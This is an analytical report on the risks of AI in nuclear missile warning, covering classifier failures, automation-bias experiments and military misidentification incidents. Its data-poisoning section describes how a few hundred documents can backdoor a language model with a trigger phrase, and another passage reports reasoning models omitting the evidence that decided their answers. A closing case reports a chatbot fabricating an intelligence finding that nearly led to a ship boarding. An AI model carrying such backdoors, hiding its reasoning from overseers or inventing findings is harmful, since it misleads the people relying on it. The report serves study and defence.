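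Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, and these had some skill at forecasting such storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. Software might similarly learn something useful about salvos in general from those fired in the Middle East, but a mass attack across the Arctic would differ in scale, location and the missiles used. The analogy is also loose because a forecasting model predicts how the atmosphere will develop, whereas a warning filter classifies what a sensor has already detected. But the finding that good results on ordinary days did not expose the weakness applies to both.

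### Changed conditions and misplaced confidence

An adversary can cause distribution shift by changing its missiles or building new ones. Stengel acknowledged that when this happens, Northrop Grumman will have to add those missiles to the training data. Someone has to know about a missile before it can be added, so the missiles an enemy has kept secret are the most likely to be missing.

A country can also cause the shift by improving its own equipment. The false-track filter was trained on archives from the older ground system. FORGE processes the same satellites' data differently and picks up fainter signals, and the satellites are due for replacement. These changes could make tracks look slightly different and confuse the filter, even if the missiles have not changed.

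Medical imaging illustrates how large the effect can be. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa, Marklund and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise tumour tissue in microscope slides from several hospitals. It was right 93.2 per cent of the time on unseen parts of the slides it had trained on, but only 70.3 per cent of the time on slides from a hospital it had not trained on. The task was the same, but hospitals stain and scan slides differently. Later researchers recovered much of the loss by artificially varying the slides' colours during training.

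That recovery is encouraging for missile warning, because engineers know in advance when they will change a satellite or a ground station. They can record data from the old and new equipment side by side and retrain. They cannot do this for an enemy's unknown missile, or for a kind of natural event that no sensor has yet recorded.

A model might be less dangerous under these conditions if its confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. Calibration would provide this, because nine in ten of the tracks that a well-calibrated model rates at 90 per cent are real. Calibration is difficult when real events are rare. Engineers often balance the training data to give a model enough real events to learn from, for instance by including equal numbers of real and false tracks, and the model then learns as though half of all tracks were real.

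Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden, Timmerman and colleagues (2022), in *The Harm of Class Imbalance Corrections for Risk Prediction Models*, tested this practice on simulated data and on the diagnosis of ovarian tumours. Models trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome, and they ranked cases by likelihood no better than models trained on the original data.

The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule. Take a model trained on equal numbers that is well calibrated for that mix, and suppose it rates a track as 99 per cent likely to be real. Those are odds of 99 to 1. In use, real tracks are outnumbered 1,200 to 1, so the correct odds are

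99 × (1 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.083,

or a probability of about 8 per cent. An engineer who knows the true ratio can make this correction in one line of code. Nobody knows the true ratio for a nuclear attack, so a confidence score for "attack" cannot be corrected in the same way.

No one can check such a score against experience either. To find out whether events rated at one in 10,000 happen that often, engineers would need tens of thousands of such ratings and a record of what followed. DIU sensibly asks bidders to test their models on representative cases, but the attack cases will have to be simulated. A score that is well calibrated in simulation may still be badly wrong about real events.

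### Deliberate interference

The problems described so far could happen by accident, but an adversary could also deliberately tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. People used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger data sets harder to poison.

Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and added documents to the training data meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up about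 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. A hundred documents did not work reliably. The models behaved normally without the phrase, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

This result bears most directly on any language model in a warning system, since these models are usually trained first on text from the open internet. The experiment tested a deliberately harmless effect, and nobody knows whether the number stays constant for much larger models. A track classifier is a different kind of model, trained on an archive that outsiders cannot reach, so poisoning it would probably take an insider or a compromised contractor. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large archive is safe. It also suggests that a model might learn to respond to a small quirk by accident, if a few hundred mislabelled tracks from one simulator all shared it.

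An adversary can deceive a sensor by giving it something misleading to detect, without tampering with the software. Dual phenomenology is meant to make this hard, because whatever fools an infrared sensor should not fool a radar. Self-driving cars use a similar principle when they combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested whether one object could escape detection by driving software that combines camera and lidar data. The software failed to detect their obstacles in more than 90 per cent of cases, and in a driving simulation the car hit the obstacle every time. The researchers had full knowledge of the software. They could also put the obstacle on the road a few metres ahead of the car, which is far easier than deceiving a satellite thousands of kilometres away by imitating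 or hiding a missile.

The percentages therefore mean little for missile warning. But the experiment undermines the assumption that two sensors are hard to fool together just because they work on different physical principles. If a single piece of software combines their data, an attacker can target that software.

### What fusion and summaries leave out

The simplest fusion error is counting the same thing twice. The warning system that Hayes describes sends each report over several communications paths so that at least one copy arrives, and a processor must then delete the duplicates. The instruction also uses the term "double release" for a single missile reported under two track numbers. Engineers know about both problems and have procedures for them. A learned fusion model adds less visible forms of double counting. For example, an intelligence report might repeat a radar detection in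 different words, and the model could treat the two as separate evidence.

An officer could catch this if the system showed the basis for its conclusion. DIU requires provenance and transparent reasoning, but it also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", and a person may have no independent way to check such patterns.

A language model's stated reasoning can leave out the evidence that decided its answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions, some of which included a hint at an answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

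The finding applies to systems that produce an explanation in words alongside an answer. If such a system fused a radar alarm with a false intelligence report and relied mainly on the report, its explanation might mention only the radar. Newer models may do better, and a fusion program built on explicit formulas doesn't have this problem, because an engineer can calculate how much each source contributed.

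Software that has to turn classified reports into part of a common picture would probably include a language model, though DIU does not ask for one by name. Language models sometimes add details that were not in their source. The test closest to a command post's work is of speech transcription, because duty officers still pass warnings by voice. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of recorded speech segments through OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers who paused for longer.

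The researchers tested a version from 2023, and many of the speakers had a language disorder, so the rate for a trained officer using current software should be lower. Even a small rate would be a concern on a poor telephone line, where long silences are normal. An invented phrase is also hard to notice because it reads as fluently as the rest.

A summary can mislead by leaving out a qualification, even if it adds nothing false. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, turned limited findings into broader ones in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of such an overstatement were nearly five times as high as in summaries by people. Scientific papers contain many hedges, and warning reports are terser, so the rate may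 not apply to them. But the most important words to keep in a warning summary are often qualifications, such as "exercise", "unconfirmed" or "one sensor only".

Summaries may also hide evidence of a fault. In June 1980, a summary that gave only the latest missile count would have left out the senseless jumps between numbers, which were one of the best signs that a machine had broken.

The developers of warning software and the armed forces keep nearly all of its test results secret. They may have run more suitable tests than the ones described here, and may have fixed some of the problems. Outside researchers can show that a type of model fails in a certain way, but they can't tell how often it would fail at the missile warning center in Colorado.

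### The simulated raid of 1979 in a modern system

Nobody has published a test of modern software on the false attack of 9 November 1979, so any account of how each kind of tool would probably have responded is inference. The response would have depended a good deal on where engineers had installed the tool.

A classifier like Northrop Grumman's would probably not have helped, because it sorts satellite tracks soon after the data reaches the ground, and the test data entered later, at NORAD. A classifier running on NORAD's own computers, just before the display, would probably have rated the simulated missiles as real. The scenario was meant to resemble a Soviet attack, so their speeds and paths would have been about right. The classifier might have scored them higher than genuine launches, since simulated tracks often lack the noise of real ones.

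Engineers make up for the lack of real attacks by training classifiers on simulated ones, which could have made this worse. If they had trained the classifier on attacks from the same simulator, the scenario would have closely matched its training examples. If they had also trained it to tell simulated tracks from real ones, it might have caught the mistake from some small trace the simulator left in its output. That protection would last only until someone improved the simulator enough to remove the trace.

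A fusion model could have done much better or much worse than the officers, depending on how it treated the absence of detections. A model that compared expected detections with actual ones could have flagged within seconds that the coastal radars showed none of the supposed submarine missiles. But a model that combined only positive reports would have had no evidence against the 1,400 missiles on the screen, and would have reported a mass attack with high confidence.

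If a fusion model had received the scenario's simulated satellite and radar messages instead of the real feeds, it would probably have counted them as two independent confirmations. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon would also have lost the evidence that showed the attack was false if the model's output had replaced their direct sensor feeds.

A language model that summarised NORAD's display would probably have described the displayed attack clearly and accurately, even though no attack was happening. It might also have added that satellites had confirmed the launches, because descriptions of missile attacks usually include such a detail. If the model had also received the sensor feeds, its summary might have mentioned first that the satellites had detected no launches, mentioned it near the end, or left it out.

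The same model could have been the most useful of the three tools if it had received NORAD's test schedule along with the warning data. The first line of its output could then have included the day's computer test.

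## Experiments on how people use automated advice

Software that listed the day's computer test first in a warning summary would help only if officers read that line and gave it enough weight. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people treat automated advice, mostly in experiments with pilots, doctors and students. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

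The bias produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice. An officer would make one by reporting an attack because the software rated it as real, even though the satellites showed no launches. People make an error of omission when they miss something that the aid did not flag, such as a real launch that a filter had marked as false.

People can also ignore good advice. In algorithm aversion, people reject a program's advice in favour of their own judgment, even when they have evidence that the program does better. In the cry-wolf effect, people stop responding to an alarm because it has so often been false. Commission errors could lead a warning centre to raise a false alarm, while omission errors or ignored alarms could lead it to miss a real attack.

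### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simple flight simulation in which they watched several gauges while doing other tasks. Half also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. These students knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

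When the computer failed to announce a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. These rates apply only to the few moments when the computer failed, but in those moments the students had all the correct readings they needed in front of them, and many had stopped checking them.

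Airline pilots made the same errors. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick, 1998) tested 25 of them in a flight simulator. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures they could have caught from other displays. The simulator also gave a false engine-fire message while the engine's other instruments stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough on its own. About two-thirds remembered at least one further sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

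A similar mistake might explain the Atlantic Command's false report of submarine missiles on 3 June 1980. The published records give no cause, but someone who had just heard reports of an attack may have read too much into an ordinary display.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

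| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated the same images without suggestions, so some of those errors might have happened anyway. The groups were also small. Even so, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions is so wide that hard images probably don't explain most of it.

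Language models have had a similar effect in at least one randomised trial with professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

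Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors with the altered ones. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done alone. But the planted errors lowered scores even though the doctors could choose whether to consult the model and had recently learned to question it.

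### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on a military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

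People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that a little knowledge produces overconfidence, which further knowledge corrects.

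The experiment is weaker evidence of bias than the paper's title suggests. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking another's suggestion. The researchers also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measured how readily people take advice more than how often it misleads them.

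In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) partly addressed both problems. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. During practice, the cadets got 77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the comparison group.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0 per cent of the time. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

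Cadets also paid more attention to how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often when it had been through extensive testing as when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. In those years many people used chatbots for the first time and saw them make mistakes.

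Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so all the cadets together had about 524 easier rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516.

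### What makes the errors more or less common

More accurate automated aids can make people worse at catching the aids' mistakes. In a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People seem to check less when checking rarely finds anything. This saves effort and is often sensible, but it leaves them less prepared for the rare failure.

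Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, found that people missed failures of a monitoring aid when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but had no such difficulty when monitoring was their only task. The evidence on time pressure from the aircraft experiments is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause.

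Expertise protects against automation bias only some of the time. It helped the radiologists, and the cadets' skill at the task may have helped them. However, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that in the 1998 simulator study, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss what the automation had not flagged. Experience can teach people to recognise a wrong answer, but years of seeing the equipment work can also lead them to trust it more.

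Studies conflict on whether people's attitudes to AI affect how they use its advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, studied people who tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was sometimes wrong. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, people with more favourable attitudes to AI did worse at the task, but only when the guidance came from AI. Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between beliefs about AI and following its wrong advice. The evidence for screening military officers for enthusiasm about AI is therefore weak.

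Making people answer for their decisions can reduce their errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who were told that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. But in the 1998 study, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no difference, though pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did better. Professionals probably assume that they will have to answer for mistakes, so telling them may add little.

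Several other remedies have failed or only partly worked. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) tested adding a second person. Crews of two followed wrong advice (commission errors) as often as people working alone, and missed as many problems that the computer had not flagged (omission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. That difference makes sense, because wrong advice gives a trained person something to question, but the same person has no prompt to remember the training when the computer misses a problem.

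Explanations of a model's advice have also helped less than hoped. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias because those parts often had little to do with the disease. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

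Conti and Romeo (2025) reviewed research on automation bias and explanations. Citing that review, Kahn and colleagues write that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

Giving people the raw data is also less protective than it sounds. In the experiments, the students had accurate gauges, the radiologists had the images, and the pilots had the engine's other instruments, but many of them either did not check this data or trusted the automated advice over it. The officers who rejected the false attack warning of November 1979 had to look at their direct sensor feeds and believe them over NORAD's display.

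### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, studied how students responded to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. This strategy is poor when missing a true alarm would do serious harm, because the students could not tell which alarms were true.

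The same habit would be disastrous among Space Force staff, who see about 1,200 false events for every real one. If they responded only as often as events are real, they would ignore nearly all of them. Removing 80 per cent of the false events would still leave about 240 for each real one. Unlike people who receive only an alarm, these staff can examine each track, and most of the false ones presumably look false.

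Air traffic controllers are a closer comparison. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more of them, but there was no evidence that they ignored true warnings or responded to them late. Controllers often moved the aircraft before the warning sounded because they were already watching the traffic on their own displays.

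False alarms may therefore do less harm if people have a good independent view of what is happening. Missile-warning staff can examine detections, but they lack the continuous picture that a controller has of every aircraft in the area. A false-track filter could reduce the cry-wolf effect, but staff might come to depend on it and make more omission errors. The published trial of Northrop Grumman's filter measured how many tracks the software sorted correctly, and no public test measures what operators do with the result.

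### Nuclear games and surveys

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that poorly designed automation could make early warning harder to understand, and that people might surrender their judgment to it in a crisis. They also expected well-designed automation to reduce accidents and give leaders more time. Both predictions are reasonable, but the paper only argues for them and reports no experiments on people.

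An undergraduate thesis later tested the danger directly. Its 113 participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had under two minutes per crisis to decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Some participants also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. In the final crisis the indicators looked mild, but this assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

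Among participants whose AI had been reliable in the four earlier crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake earlier. Seeing a single mistake seems to have been enough to make people look at the indicators again.

These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the main comparison is between 11 people who launched in one group and three who launched in another. Most participants had no relevant expertise. The study had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. It is still the most relevant public experiment on this question, because participants had evidence that contradicted the AI and had to choose between the two.

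*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used far more experienced players but tested a different weakness. In its wargame, 580 people formed 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial crisis with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers told some teams that the neighbour could probably disable their nuclear command system with a cyberattack, some that they could do this to the neighbour, some both, and some neither.

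No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of two scenarios. In the more severe one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike, 9 per cent did. All of these teams had a cyberweapon that could attack the neighbour's command system. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that had the cyberweapon and were not vulnerable themselves, and 11 per cent among those that had it and were vulnerable. If the researchers split the teams about evenly, 21 per cent is only about six teams, so the exact rates are uncertain.

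Many players who knew their own command system was vulnerable said this made them more cautious, but some of their teams planned to pass launch authority to lower commanders or automate it. The players' caution may not carry over to a false warning, because the vulnerability in the game threatened a state's ability to launch and did not put false missiles on a screen. A player who thinks the launch system may fail has a reason to avoid a nuclear exchange, but one who thinks missiles are already on the way may feel pressure to launch.

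Players in the game trusted the cyberweapon but tended to play down the vulnerability, even though the cards describing them used nearly identical language about how likely an attack was to work and how long its effects might last. In the severe scenario, just over 30 per cent of teams without the weapon included it in their plans, although nobody had told them they had it. People under pressure may treat a doubtful report as reliable if it supports something they already want to do.

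*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis at a workshop by the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former officials and security specialists. Each group of participants played the simulation three times. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third also included automated warnings about points where bias might affect a decision.

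Participants said they tended to accept the AI's output when it agreed with their expectations and to disregard it when it did not. One said that it "confirmed what we were already thinking". If they are right, automation bias and algorithm aversion both result from the same habit. In a crisis, an officer who already feared an attack might accept a false warning, and a colleague who had ruled out an attack might dismiss a true one.

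The workshop cannot show how strong this tendency is, because the published findings are participants' reflections, not measurements. Every group also played the rounds in the same order. If decisions had improved in the third round, the reason might have been that everyone had already played the same crisis twice, rather than the bias warnings.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on related crisis games, held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI and observed no effect on strategy. This result concerns fear of a rival's AI rather than trust in one's own.

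Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game*, run from 2021 to 2023, is the design closest to a warning centre. It varied the structure of an early-warning network to see how this affected nuclear stability. No result has been published, and the archive's entry describes the players and format but gives no outcome. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* called for governments and funders to support many more games with an experimental design.

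### From the laboratory to a warning centre

Laboratory rates of commission error probably overstate how often a warning crew would believe a false warning of attack in quiet times. The pilots had good reason to take a fire message seriously, because engines do catch fire. A duty officer in quiet times would strongly doubt a warning of nuclear attack, because every earlier one has been false. In a crisis, the officer would have more reason to believe the warning, as the pilots did.

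Omission errors are a greater concern in ordinary times. A filter that labels a track as false will nearly always be right, because almost all tracks are false. An operator could accept every rejection for months without seeing a mistake. According to Lyell and Coiera's review, people check least under these conditions.

People miss rare things even without an automated aid. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Missile-warning staff get some practice from seeing real launches, but they have never seen a real attack on their own country.

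Exercises can include simulated attacks and software failures. The West Point results and the undergraduate thesis both give some reason to think this would help. But the AI in the thesis failed in one of four practice crises, and participants took the final test minutes later. A crew might see an equally memorable failure once a year and work with reliable software every day in between. No one has published a test of how long the effect of seeing a failure lasts.

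It is also uncertain whether teamwork helps. The two-person crews in the flight simulations did no better than individuals, possibly because both people were relying on the same computer. Officers at separate command posts with different data are better placed to notice an error, as they were in June 1980, when their screens did not match. Rank can reduce that benefit. Pogrebna and Paul's participants worried that a group would adopt a doubtful interpretation because a confident or senior person had proposed it. However, some teams in Schneider's game overruled members who wanted to use nuclear weapons.

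Researchers often use students or the general public because officers and ministers are hard to recruit, which can produce misleading results. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, surveyed British members of Parliament and members of the public about Russian nuclear threats. The public, but not the politicians, thought that threats backed by an automated launch system were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. The survey was about threats, not warnings, but it suggests that decision-makers may judge automation differently from the people in most experiments.

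No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a real nuclear warning. Fear of a catastrophic mistake might make officers check everything twice, but it might also narrow their attention to the most alarming display, or make them defer to a machine so that the decision is not theirs alone. Petrov had debugged his system's software himself, an advantage none of the participants in these studies had.

Rare errors would be hard to measure even in a perfect simulation. Suppose a well-trained crew wrongly confirmed one false attack in 1,000. Researchers would need to stage about 3,000 convincing false attacks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. NORAD would have needed more than 1,100 years to accumulate that many cases at the rate it held threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

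## Failures of automated and AI-assisted military systems in the field

Conventional warfare provides some evidence that experiments cannot, because people who use automated systems in combat know that a mistake may kill someone. Air defence is the closest comparison to missile warning, because its crews also have to decide from a symbol on a screen whether an object in the sky is an incoming missile.

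### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with software, and fires interceptors at those that look hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. As it descended, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded signal to the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder, which should reply automatically, but got no answer. They fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

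In 2004, a British board of inquiry estimated that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of the air traffic.

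The board found the crew fully trained, but their training had focused more on generic threats than on the weapons Iraq had, and had not taught them to spot false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Further tracking had cleared up a similar mistake about the Norwegian rocket in 1995, but a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its own radar has a strong reason not to wait.

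A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot interceptors shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US investigators found that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, gives a different account in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the launchers were on standby, but the crew had left the system in automatic mode. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently just as a precaution, and the system fired without the officer having decided to shoot. In Scharre's account, the track was false, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18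 instead.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked poorly and that Patriot units had too little information from other sensors. It also criticised how the Army operated the system. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged.

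With so many friendly flights, even very good software will mistake some aircraft for missiles. If it misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, it would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three in ten of the missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. An operator who had learned only that the software was right 99.99 per cent of the time would not know how many of the missiles it showed were false.

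John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, blamed the Army for the crews' uncritical trust in the system. He later wrote that tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, and that the Army had neither fixed the problem properly nor taught operators about it.

Patriot crews and nuclear warning officers both rely on automated classification, have very little time, and monitor a sky in which nearly everything is harmless. But a Patriot crew can fire on its own authority, and the crew that shot down the Tornado thought their lives were at stake. A warning officer at NORAD can only pass on a judgment, which other command posts can challenge. The 2003 shootdowns are therefore good evidence that trained crews will believe a display that wrongly shows a missile, but weaker evidence of how a chain of command would respond.

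### The USS Gettysburg

A US Navy cruiser made a similar mistake in December 2024, with much newer equipment. The USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* reports that between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. the cruiser fired two missiles at two American jets returning to the carrier. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The other passed within a plane's length or two of its target.

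Earlier that evening the ship had lost Link 16, the data link through which American ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, for about three hours. It came back just after nine, more than two hours before the shooting, but the two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly". Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

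That false belief made silence misleading. An aircraft's failure to answer is suspicious only if IFF is working, because when IFF has failed, no aircraft answers. The officers who rejected the false attack of November 1979 also relied on silence from the infrared satellites, but they knew the satellites were working normally.

Outside the cruiser Gettysburg, the first clear sign of the error came when a legal officer in the strike group noticed friendly ("blue") tracks on what the ship was treating as an anti-ship missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

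The Navy's investigators called the cruiser captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). They also wrote that his team had been unable to help him regain a clear picture of events. When commanders reassigned jets that evening from the strike mission to defend against incoming drones and missiles, the captain had called his superiors to raise his concern about the plan.

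This case is a little less relevant to nuclear warning than Patriot's, because the published findings emphasize failed communications and bad judgment more than software that positively identified a missile. It is still useful evidence on second opinions. Someone with a different view of the same airspace noticed the mistake, but firing both missiles took only about a minute, and the people who could have stopped the firing took longer than that to act on what they heard.

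### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that the error came from a chatbot.

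According to a CNN article reposted by nuclear-news (2026), a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped to produce it and called off the boarding.

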